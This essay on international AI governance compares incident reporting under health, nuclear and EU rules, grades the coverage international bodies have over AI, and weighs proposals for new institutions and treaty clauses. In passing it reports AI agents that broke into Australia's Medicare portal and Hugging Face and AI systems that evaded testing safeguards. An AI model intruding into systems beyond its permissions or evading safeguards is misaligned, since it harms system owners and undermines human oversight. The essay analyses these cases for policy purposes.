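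The transfer column matters little in this case because no goods or weights were transferred. The emergency response was entirely Australian, which was enough for one old statistics portal. It would not have been enough if the agent had entered systems in ten countries, because no international body is responsible for warning the other nine.

The United States can veto any binding measure on such a case in the UN Security Council. The Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI on 23 September, hours before Albanese's announcement. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that France argued the subject was within the Council's remit, because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to get. But the American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue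 "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On enforcement, HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". But the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and it sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government may well pass a strict law in 2027, but in early December 2026 Australia still had no such reporting duty.

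In the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, by contrast, the victim disclosed the attack first, on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because it then reviewed its earlier training and testing. The UN's scientific panel described the Hugging Face breach in a September brief, but it could not have demanded the logs in July. Because Hugging Face is a private company, a rule that made developers report only intrusions into government systems would not have covered this breach.

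### What the rules for outbreaks and reactors would have required

Governments have already agreed on how to warn each other about epidemics and nuclear accidents. The table compares those agreements with the EU's rules for AI and with the channel the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.

| | Who must report | To whom | What triggers a report | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's International Health Regulations | Governments | The WHO | An event that meets two of four tests | Within 24 hours of assessing it |
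| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Governments | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | "Forthwith" |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | The European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | Act: "without undue delay"; code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
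| US–China channel | Not published | The other government | Not published | Not published |

Under the health regulations, a government must report an event to the WHO if it meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it might spread abroad, and it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. The government must therefore report even if nobody has yet proved what caused the outbreak. It should assess an urgent event within 48 hours, and then has 24 hours to tell the WHO. If the WHO hears rumours first, it can ask the government to verify them and expect an initial reply within a day.

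States adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which Sweden had detected before the Soviet Union announced it. The convention does not set a notification deadline in hours, but it covers accidents at facilities run by companies and puts the duty to notify on the government with jurisdiction over them. A similar rule for AI would have made the United States responsible for telling Australia what OpenAI's agent had done.

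If a deadline like the WHO's had started running when OpenAI recorded the incident on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The warning would also have reached a staffed office, since both systems require governments to keep a contact point available around the clock. But both systems place the duty to report on governments, and the US government could not have passed on a warning about the Medicare portal unless OpenAI had told it first. An AI version would also have to require companies to report.

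The EU puts the duty to report directly on the developer. The AI Act's list of serious incidents includes death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Medicare agent read some statistics and file names, which doesn't fit any of these categories. The code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them. But the agent was an internal research model that OpenAI may never have offered in Europe, so probably neither the Act nor the code applied to it.

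None of these rules ensures that a government tells the truth. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no government ever reported an accident. Neighbouring countries still knew that something had leaked. An AI agent leaves only entries in a server's log, and Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the entries in its own logs.

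### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

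The channel is needed because Beijing might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack if an American company's agent got into a Chinese power station's network. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argues this in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same report quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks who sits at each end of the channel and whether the text defines an "incident".

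Neither government has answered in public. In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention the channel. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

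A direct line between two governments can also fail because one side chooses not to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Such a line also would not have helped Australia.

### A published model that helps with a toxin

Suppose a Canadian company publishes a model's weights. Two weeks later, Britain's AISI downloads the model, tests it, and finds that it would seriously help someone trying to make ricin, which the chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover.

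At least six international bodies have some role in dealing with ricin. The OPCW can inspect plants that declare making it. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention can discuss whether Canada is meeting its duty to prevent biological weapons. The Security Council's 1540 Committee can ask what laws Canada has to stop terrorists from acquiring such weapons. The Australia Group lists ricin for export control. If somebody used the toxin, the UN Secretary-General could investigate and the WHO could help doctors identify and treat the poisoning.

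None of the six can examine the model. An OPCW member can request a challenge inspection only if it suspects Canada of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, and publishing a general-purpose model probably doesn't break it. Members of the biological convention can call a formal consultative meeting, as Cuba did in 1997 and Russia in 2022, but neither meeting settled the accusation. The convention's few staff in Geneva have no mandate to test software.

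The European Commission comes closest if the model is on the EU market, but it has the power to test and withdraw only general-purpose models. A small model trained only on proteins or chemical reactions might give more dangerous help than a general-purpose model and still not count as one.

The quickest remedy would probably be to phone the private company whose website hosts the weights and ask it to remove them. That would slow the spread but would not recall the copies already downloaded, and it would depend on the company's goodwill.

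AISI would also have to decide whom to tell. A public warning would help defenders, but it would also reveal to would-be poisoners which model to download. The OPCW has rules for handling confidential information from its members, but no duty or procedure covers a dangerous finding about a model. AISI could privately inform the developer, the Canadian government and its partners in the international network of testing institutes. China is not in that network, so nobody would have to tell the Chinese government, even though would-be poisoners in China could download the model too.

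All six bodies are in the bottom row of the grid, but the problem in this case is in the rows for model weights and dangerous capabilities.

### The completed grid

No official body has graded the 24 cells, so the grades below are an interpretation of the rules in force in early December 2026, and a careful reader could change several of them. "Binding" means nearly every state has legal duties covering nuclear, chemical and biological materials. "Partial" means the duties cover only some states or part of the subject, or that a veto can block action. "Voluntary" means an arrangement exists but nobody has to follow it. "+ EU" marks a binding power that exists only in EU law. Powers that only a national government holds do not count.

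| | Set rules | Collect declarations and incident reports | Inspect | Restrict transfers | Respond to emergencies | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | None + EU: duties begin at 10^25 operations | None + EU: developers notify large training runs | None | Voluntary + EU: the Wassenaar list; the EU's own list is law | None | None + EU: fines for hiding a large run |
| Model weights | Voluntary + EU: UN cyber norms and the G7 code; the EU requires security | Voluntary: signatories of the EU's code report thefts | None + EU: the Commission can check compliance | None | Partial: the Budapest Convention helps police trace thieves | None + EU: fines for poor security |
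| Dangerous capabilities | Voluntary + EU: network guides and ISO standards; the EU requires tests | Voluntary + EU: the OECD's framework; the EU's reporting duty | Voluntary + EU: joint tests by institutes; the Commission can test | None | Voluntary: the UN's directory of cyber contacts | None + EU: the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Hazardous materials | Binding: the weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 | Partial: nuclear material and chemicals, but not germs | Partial: nuclear material and chemicals, but hardly any germs | Binding: Resolution 1540 | Binding: the health regulations, with help from the IAEA and OPCW | Partial: the Security Council, subject to vetoes |

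The transfers grade is the most debatable in the compute row. American export controls restrict chips more than anything else in the table, but they are national law. The EU's fines for hiding a training run also provide weak coverage, because the Commission cannot cut off anyone's chip supply.

For model weights, the entry under reports could be "+ EU" instead of "Voluntary", because the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. However, only the voluntary code of practice expressly includes stolen weights. The entry under inspection would be "None" if an inspection has to include a visit. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, but the Act's rules for these models do not mention entering a developer's building. The Budapest Convention counts as "Partial" because it requires its parties to help one another, but only in dealing with crimes.

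The emergency cell for dangerous capabilities would be "Voluntary" even without the US–China channel, since governments can already use the UN's directory to warn one another. A working channel would strengthen the case for that grade but not change it. The Future of Life Institute's map, which lists no initiatives for emergency response, would then need a new entry.

In the bottom row, "Binding" under emergencies is generous. The health regulations cover illness of any origin, including poisoning and radiation, but the United States left the WHO in January 2026. "Binding" under rules is also generous, because the IAEA has only a voluntary code for radioactive sources such as medical caesium. The Security Council's powers could have justified "Binding" under enforcement if five of its members could not veto its decisions.

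Without EU law, international bodies have binding or partial authority in 7 of the 24 cells, 6 of them in the bottom row. Counting voluntary arrangements as coverage raises the total to 14, counting EU law instead raises it to 18, and counting both raises it to 20. Two accurate reports on the same bodies could therefore put coverage at 29 per cent or 83 per cent, depending on what they count. Four cells are empty under every method: inspecting compute, responding to emergencies that involve it, and restricting transfers of weights or of dangerous capabilities.

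The larger figures are also fragile, because ten of the eleven EU entries depend on one law, the AI Act, which the EU could amend.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count a declaration as a power. To tell them apart, ask what happens to a company that refuses to comply. Nothing happens to a developer that ignores the OECD's framework, so the framework belongs under "Voluntary" however many governments endorsed it. A promised law can also be mistaken for an existing one. Somebody who had read only the headlines of 10 November might have recorded a reporting duty that Australia didn't have.

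People who map authority also forget to check which countries are missing. Counting only the arrangements that both the United States and China have joined reduces the 14 cells outside EU law to 9. The Budapest Convention drops out because China isn't a party, and so do the Wassenaar Arrangement, the OECD's framework and the network's joint tests. So does the EU's code, because it binds neither government. Three of the remaining nine concern AI: the UN's voluntary cyber norms, the ISO's voluntary standards and the UN's directory of contacts. On this count, no binding international authority over compute, weights or dangerous capabilities applies to both of the countries where companies build most of the leading models.

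People can mistake a strong national power for international coverage, particularly if they live in the country that holds it. For example, the US government issued a directive to Anthropic in June, but a Brazilian official worried about a dangerous model could not have asked an international body for a similar one.

Finally, some overlap is useful, as it is for ricin and would have been for the Medicare portal. OpenAI sent its warning to one mailbox, where it sat unread for a day and a half, and ASD heard nothing for another four days. OpenAI could have met a requirement to notify ASD as well by sending one more email.

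## One new agency, several existing bodies, or neither

Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. They disagreed about who should fill the gaps in authority over AI. Some leaders want a new international institution. The United States wants each country to regulate for itself, while China wants the UN to play the central role and has founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. Some scholars think governments would do better to connect existing bodies.

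### The proposals for a new institution

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They cited AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and warnings that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks. They want companies to have independent evaluators test models before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

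The declaration's wording is cautious. "Explore" does not commit anyone to founding anything, and "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or only publishing a method for others to use. The leaders call for "mandatory" testing, but they direct this demand at companies, which cannot make a test a legal requirement for themselves. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes the declaration as a call for binding government oversight, but the declaration does not use the word "binding". The Hindustan Times points out that the declaration also does not specify the thresholds.

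Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a UN *framework convention* on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way.

Balakrishnan also said that AI might need an institution with some of the functions of the ITU, which sets technical standards, and the IAEA, which carries out verification. He cited them as models, since neither has a mandate to do this work for AI. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* takes him to mean that the two jobs need separate institutions, but CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he spoke of a single institution.

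Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He would start with steps governments can take without trusting each other much, such as making their tests comparable and reporting serious incidents across borders quickly. He also wants any arrangement to give a real role to countries without advanced models. But he told journalists it was too early to conclude that a convention was necessary, CNA reports. By contrast, a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, urges the General Assembly to start negotiations. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed it, according to Biometric Update.

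At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so it will be up to his successor to pursue the idea.

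The first opportunity was an informal meeting of the General Assembly, due on 15 December, to build support for the next session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The General Assembly created both the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel in August 2025. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Guterres said the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD and the G7 and help different sets of rules work together.

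Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where Guterres announced a global fund for AI and a child-safety pledge, among other initiatives. Every country can speak at the Dialogue, but it does not negotiate treaties. Only a separate decision by states, such as a General Assembly resolution, could start formal talks on a convention.

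Some critics who want stricter control of AI companies think all this is a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the US government to enforce existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

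Spielkamp is right about the delay, but laws against hacking generally require intent, which was apparently missing in the Medicare case. Stricter enforcement of the laws he has in mind would also do little for a country outside the EU and the United States.

### The American objection to global governance

France, which held the UN Security Council presidency, convened the meeting on AI on 23 September. The speakers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

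Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", using President Trump's preferred word for AI. He supports international dialogue but thinks national governments should make the rules, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said that Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans, and told the Council, "You should do the same for your people." He also said his government already worked with the leading laboratories on testing, had set up clearinghouses for fixing software flaws, and had clarified which existing laws applied to harmful uses.

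This argument has some merit. National governments hold most of the powers that can stop an AI company, and voters can remove a government that misuses them. But the customers abroad who lost access to Anthropic's models in June had no vote in the United States.

Regulating country by country also gives some countries much more power than others. The United States can decide which customers a Malaysian data centre may serve using American chips, but Malaysia has no similar power over a data centre in Texas. A country without chip factories or AI companies may have little influence over how anyone builds the models its citizens use, whatever laws it passes.

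The American position does allow some cooperation. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, reports that Washington had proposed an incident-notification mechanism to China before the two presidents met. The United States also cooperates on chip supply through the Pax Silica coalition. In both cases it chose its partners and kept its own powers.

### China, the UN and the organisation in Shanghai

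At the same Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of AI governance as soon as possible. According to the Russian technology site CNews, citing Politico, he asked for technical standards, better regulation and emergency response measures. He also accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority. He wanted the system based on consensus, which could let any state, including China, block a rule it disliked.

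China's other project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which in June 2026 had little more than a name and a host city. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the number of signatories later reached 38.

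After the signing, China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says China was the first founding member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of Russia's decree, so the organisation's legal starting date is uncertain. In early November, China said preparations for full operation were still under way.

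WAICO has a broad mandate that centres on cooperation rather than enforcement. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), which reproduces the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, says that the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Russian news agency Interfax lists its main functions as aligning technical standards, making AI products work with one another, and encouraging open-source development. Zakon.kz, a Kazakh news site, adds that WAICO will try to narrow the technology gap between countries and will deal only with civilian uses. None of these summaries mentions inspectors, incident reports or powers over companies.

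WAICO therefore looks more like a development organisation with an interest in standards than a safety agency. President Xi Jinping presented it in July as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Its members may well value development help more than inspections. A health ministry in Zambia, for example, is more likely to need help adapting a medical model than advice on stopping a training run of 10^26 operations.

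### Connecting the bodies that already exist

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued against waiting for a new institution in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024). They thought a new agency would face two obstacles: governments are reluctant to limit themselves because AI is central to competition between states, and the international institutions that might help them cooperate already work badly. They therefore recommended strengthening the existing regime complex by coordinating its members better and giving them more staff and expertise.

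This approach would help in a case like the one involving the published model and ricin. An agreement between the OPCW and the network of testing institutes could specify whom a tester should call, how both sides would protect the details, and who would warn governments outside the network. The UN, the OPCW and the WHO already had agreements of this sort when they sent their joint team to Syria in 2013.

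An existing body can also move quickly into a new subject that is close to its old one. Biometric Update reports that the ITU group responsible for security standards increased its work items on AI agents from 8 to 25 in a year. The group is working on matters such as how to identify an agent and what records it must leave. Such records would have helped the investigators of the Medicare break-in. But ITU standards are voluntary, and coordination with other bodies would not change that.

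Scholars were debating whether to centralise AI governance before most of today's AI bodies existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared the histories of trade, environmental and security institutions. They thought a central body could have more political influence and would make it cheaper for small countries to take part, but that it would be slow to create and hard to reform. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few states would accept and weak rules that nearly all would. They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of problems could be better than fragmentation, but that being stuck with a badly designed one could be worse.

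Taking part has become more work since they wrote. Kenya, for instance, belongs to the network of testing institutes, endorsed the September declaration and signed the WAICO agreement. It also has to prepare for the Global Dialogue and for ITU and weapons treaty meetings. A large foreign ministry can send a specialist to each, but a small one may have to send the same person to all of them, or send nobody.

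### Is the IAEA the right model?

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison was already popular with AI companies. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced projects. Their version, which would have inspected systems, required audits and restricted deployment, was considerably stronger than the institution in the September declaration.

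Hostile powers can build an inspectorate together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when both helped draft the IAEA's statute at the height of the Cold War. Governments also accepted inspections partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The real role that Balakrishnan insists every country should have, and the help that WAICO promises its members, could be similar incentives in an agreement on AI.

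But the United States and the Soviet Union had the advantage of creating an agency to watch other countries, since IAEA inspections mainly restrict those without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to watch the United States and China first, because their companies build most of the leading models. If it exempted the leading countries, as the nuclear system does, it would miss most of the danger.

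AI inspections would also differ from nuclear ones in what they examine. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation specialist, was an early sceptic of copying the IAEA, in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, but there is no agreed "significant quantity" of dangerous AI capability. They can also confirm that plutonium is present without learning how to build a bomb, whereas testing an AI model thoroughly requires access to the model itself, which is the company's most valuable secret.

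The IAEA is still a reasonable model for the compute row of the grid, since inspectors can count chips. The OPCW is probably a better precedent for testing AI models. It inspects private companies, its duties apply equally to the United States and China, and its drafters negotiated detailed rules with the chemical industry to protect trade secrets. It also sends samples to approved laboratories instead of doing all the analysis itself, which would suit a world where a few national institutes have most of the skill.

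The phrase "an IAEA for AI" also hides a choice of functions. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the proposals in *International AI Institutions* (2023) and sorted them into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies
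- doing joint research
- distributing benefits and access

The institution in the September declaration would combine at least three of these, because setting standards, verifying compliance and convening states in a crisis are different kinds of work. The UN's scientific panel already does the first, and WAICO's main purpose is closest to the last. So when a colleague supports "an IAEA", a negotiator should ask which of the IAEA's several jobs the colleague means, since a government might want the technical help but not the inspectors.

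### How long it would take

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. If talks on an AI agency began at the Global Dialogue in May 2027 and went equally fast, the agency would open around the end of 2030. But the early IAEA had few facilities to inspect. Its comprehensive inspections began only in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty required them.

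The OPCW took longer to create. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980 and finished the treaty in 1992, which took effect in 1997. The inspectors could start work almost immediately because states had spent the previous four years recruiting and training them.

A framework convention can be faster because it postpones the difficult parts. Governments negotiated the climate convention in about 15 months, from February 1991 to May 1992, but the first binding limits on emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. Guterres's deadline of November 2027 might therefore be realistic for a statement of principles and perhaps a small secretariat, but not for inspections.

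WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, partly because its members have to do so little. Linking existing bodies could be even quicker, since two secretariats can often exchange information without new treaty powers. The bilateral channel between the United States and China should have been the quickest option, but more than two months after it was announced, neither government had said it was working.

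The Security Council could in theory create binding duties faster than any other body. In September 2003, President Bush asked for what became Resolution 1540, and the Council adopted it seven months later. A similar resolution on AI would need the consent of the United States, and Kratsios has made it fairly plain that the United States would refuse.

### Who has the expertise

A new agency would start with no experts and would have to compete with companies and national institutes to hire from the same small group. It could also run short of money. The OPCW was pausing operational work in December because members had not paid. Existing bodies have nuclear inspectors, chemists and epidemiologists, but hardly any of their staff could test an AI agent on a simulated company network.

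The American approach leaves the expertise in the companies and in institutes like CAISI. This works well for the United States, but a country without an institute has to rely on another government's assessment of a model, which is one reason the September declaration calls for "trusted evaluation" in every region. WAICO could train people in its member countries, but China's technology sector can most readily teach them to build and use AI. Looking for dangerous capabilities is a narrower skill, and the published summaries do not mention teaching it.

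An agency could rely partly on outside experts. It might employ a few dozen specialists to choose the tests and approve institutes in several countries to run them. But it would then depend on those institutes, so it would need a way to check their results, which a government might have reasons to distort.

### Shopping for the easiest forum

When several bodies deal with the same subject, a state can take an issue to the one whose rules suit it. Scholars call this *forum shopping*. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries thought the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, protected patents and copyrights too weakly. They moved the subject into the trade talks that created the WTO, where they had more to bargain with. The resulting 1994 agreement was much stricter, and a government that broke it risked trade sanctions. Forum shopping can produce stronger rules,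 but they tend to be the ones powerful states want.

Governments can choose among many international forums on AI. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa all endorsed the September declaration, and the Russian site 360.ru also lists them among the first WAICO signatories. Taking part in both may be sensible, since they can learn from each group. But if WAICO and the network of testing institutes published different standards for the same kind of model, a government could adopt the easier standard and accurately describe it as international. Singapore's framework convention could reduce this risk if the parties agreed on one source of standards.

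A single agency would give its members less opportunity for forum shopping, or choosing whichever body suits them best, but any state could still refuse to join. Linking existing bodies would do less to prevent forum shopping, because states could still choose among them. Under the American approach, companies would do much of the shopping themselves, by testing or releasing models in whichever country scrutinized them least.

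### Getting the United States and China to take part

Neither the United States nor China signed the September declaration, but they would probably have different reasons for staying out of an agency. The United States objects to global governance in principle, while Fu's speech suggests that China might accept a UN system whose rules it could help write and, if necessary, block. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) likewise describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN.

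Other states could start negotiations without the United States. In December 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to draft the UN's convention on cybercrime, although the United States and the EU were opposed. Both then joined the negotiations because they preferred influencing the text to leaving it to Russia, which had proposed the convention. The General Assembly adopted it five years later. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so Singapore and its allies could begin in the same way, but they could not make the United States ratify the result.

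A treaty can make it expensive for countries to stay out. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so American chemical companies stood to lose exports if the United States didn't join, and they lobbied for it to do so. The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, five days before it was due to take effect with or without the United States.

The signatories of the September declaration have some similar leverage. The Netherlands licenses the export of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and the EU can keep a model off its market. But the signatories depend on American models, chips and cloud services, and a threat to cut off trade could hurt them more than it would hurt the United States.

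Linking existing bodies is the only multilateral option that would include both countries from the start, since both belong to the IAEA, the OPCW, the ITU and the main standards organisations. This is a considerable advantage, but it could be lost. The Trump administration has already withdrawn from several UN agencies and might leave another if members tried to turn it into an AI regulator.

### What each choice would do to the coverage grid

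Governments can combine these choices, and under the September declaration they should build on existing mechanisms. The table covers each choice separately to show what it would add to international coverage. It relies on the most likely meaning of each proposal, which is generous to those described in only a sentence or two.

| Choice | Cells it would fill or strengthen | Cells it would leave empty | Cells it might fill twice |
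|---|---|---|---|
| New institution, as in the September declaration | Dangerous capabilities: rules, reports, inspection and emergencies | Most of compute and weights; transfers and enforcement for dangerous capabilities | Rules and inspection, alongside the testing network, ISO and the European Commission |
| UN framework convention, as Singapore suggests | Rules for dangerous capabilities first; inspection and reports if later protocols provide for them | Whatever the protocols omit, probably including transfers | Rules, if it creates its own standards instead of adopting existing ones |
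| Stronger links among existing bodies | Dangerous capabilities: reports and emergencies, especially where chemicals or germs are involved | All four cells that are empty now | Fewer than today, if the bodies accept each other's work |
| National regulation with selective cooperation, as the United States prefers | Dangerous capabilities: reports and emergencies, but only between the countries in each deal | Nearly everything else at international level | Inspection, because each country may repeat the same tests |
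| A UN-centred system with WAICO, as China prefers | Dangerous capabilities: voluntary rules, and emergencies if the UN adopts Fu's measures | Inspection, transfers and enforcement for compute, weights and dangerous capabilities | Rules, alongside ISO, the ITU and the testing network |

Of the four empty cells, a new institution could most easily fill the one for inspecting compute. But its members would have to define the thresholds partly by the size of a training run, and the September declaration mentions only capability. WAICO is unlikely to restrict transfers, because it exists largely to encourage them.

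The row for weights would change least. A rule requiring developers to test a model before release would cover publishing the weights, and a company might keep them private after a bad result. The rule would not address theft of the weights before the test.

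## How a treaty can settle who does what

The September declaration, Singapore's suggestion and China's proposals all leave open how a new institution would fit in with existing ones. Drafters have several legal tools for settling this. The simplest is a sentence stating which treaty prevails, and the most elaborate is a body that two organisations run together.

### Which treaty prevails

In most countries a constitution overrides an ordinary law. Treaties mostly have no such ranking because international law has no central legislator, as the legal commentary *Article 30. Application of successive treaties relating to the same subject matter* points out. The main exception is the UN Charter, which overrides its members' other treaties.

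Drafters can write a rule into a treaty for handling inconsistencies with other treaties. If they don't, Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies one. *Successive Treaties*, a chapter in a textbook on treaty law, treats Article 30 as a residual rule that applies when neither an express clause nor careful interpretation has removed the inconsistency.

Suppose Canada, Japan and Brazil have a treaty that requires them to share AI models for research, and a later treaty bans its members from sending certain model weights abroad. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if all three join the later treaty, it prevails wherever the two are incompatible. If only Canada and Japan join, the later treaty governs relations between them, but the earlier one still governs relations between Canada and Brazil. Canada must then break its promise either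 to share the weights with Brazil or to Japan not to send them abroad. Article 30 determines which treaty applies between each pair of countries, but it doesn't remove this conflict between Canada's obligations.

Article XIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides that nothing in the convention limits the obligations states assumed under the 1925 Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. The article preserves only obligations. Many states had joined the Geneva Protocol while reserving a right to retaliate with chemical weapons, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot use Article XIII to keep that right, because the convention bans the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances. An AI treaty could copy this wording so that a government could not cite a model's good test result as an excuse for neglecting its duties under the weapons treaties.

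When negotiators cannot agree which treaty should prevail, they sometimes write both positions into the text. The preamble to the 2000 Cartagena Protocol, which covers genetically modified organisms that cross borders, states that the protocol does not change states' rights under existing agreements, then adds that this does not subordinate the protocol to those agreements. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's delays in approving modified crops, a WTO panel found in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account because some WTO members, including the three complainants, had not joined it. Even a clear clause on which treaty prevails would probably not have helped the EU against countries that had never accepted it.

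### Promising not to undermine other bodies

A treaty can also protect existing organisations without ranking itself below their rules. The most recent large example is the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. LSE's *What was the need for the BBNJ Agreement* describes the earlier arrangements as a patchwork of bodies with overlapping mandates and significant gaps. Regional organisations manage fishing, the International Maritime Organization regulates ships, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining. According to the American Society of International Law, states adopted the agreement in June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026, 120 days after Morocco became the sixtieth state to ratify it.

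Article 5 requires members to apply the agreement in a way that "does not undermine" existing treaties and bodies. The General Assembly had set this condition in 2015, before the negotiations began, and countries with large fishing fleets would probably not have taken part without it. Chile repeated the point in a declaration, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Chapter XXI*. The declaration names the Antarctic treaties, the South Pacific fisheries organisation, the seabed authority and the maritime organisation.

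Under the agreement, a conference of members can create marine reserves. But if a measure falls within another body's powers, the conference can only recommend it. For example, it could declare a reserve around an underwater mountain in the South Pacific, but it would have to ask the fisheries organisation to ban trawling there and the maritime organisation to reroute ships.

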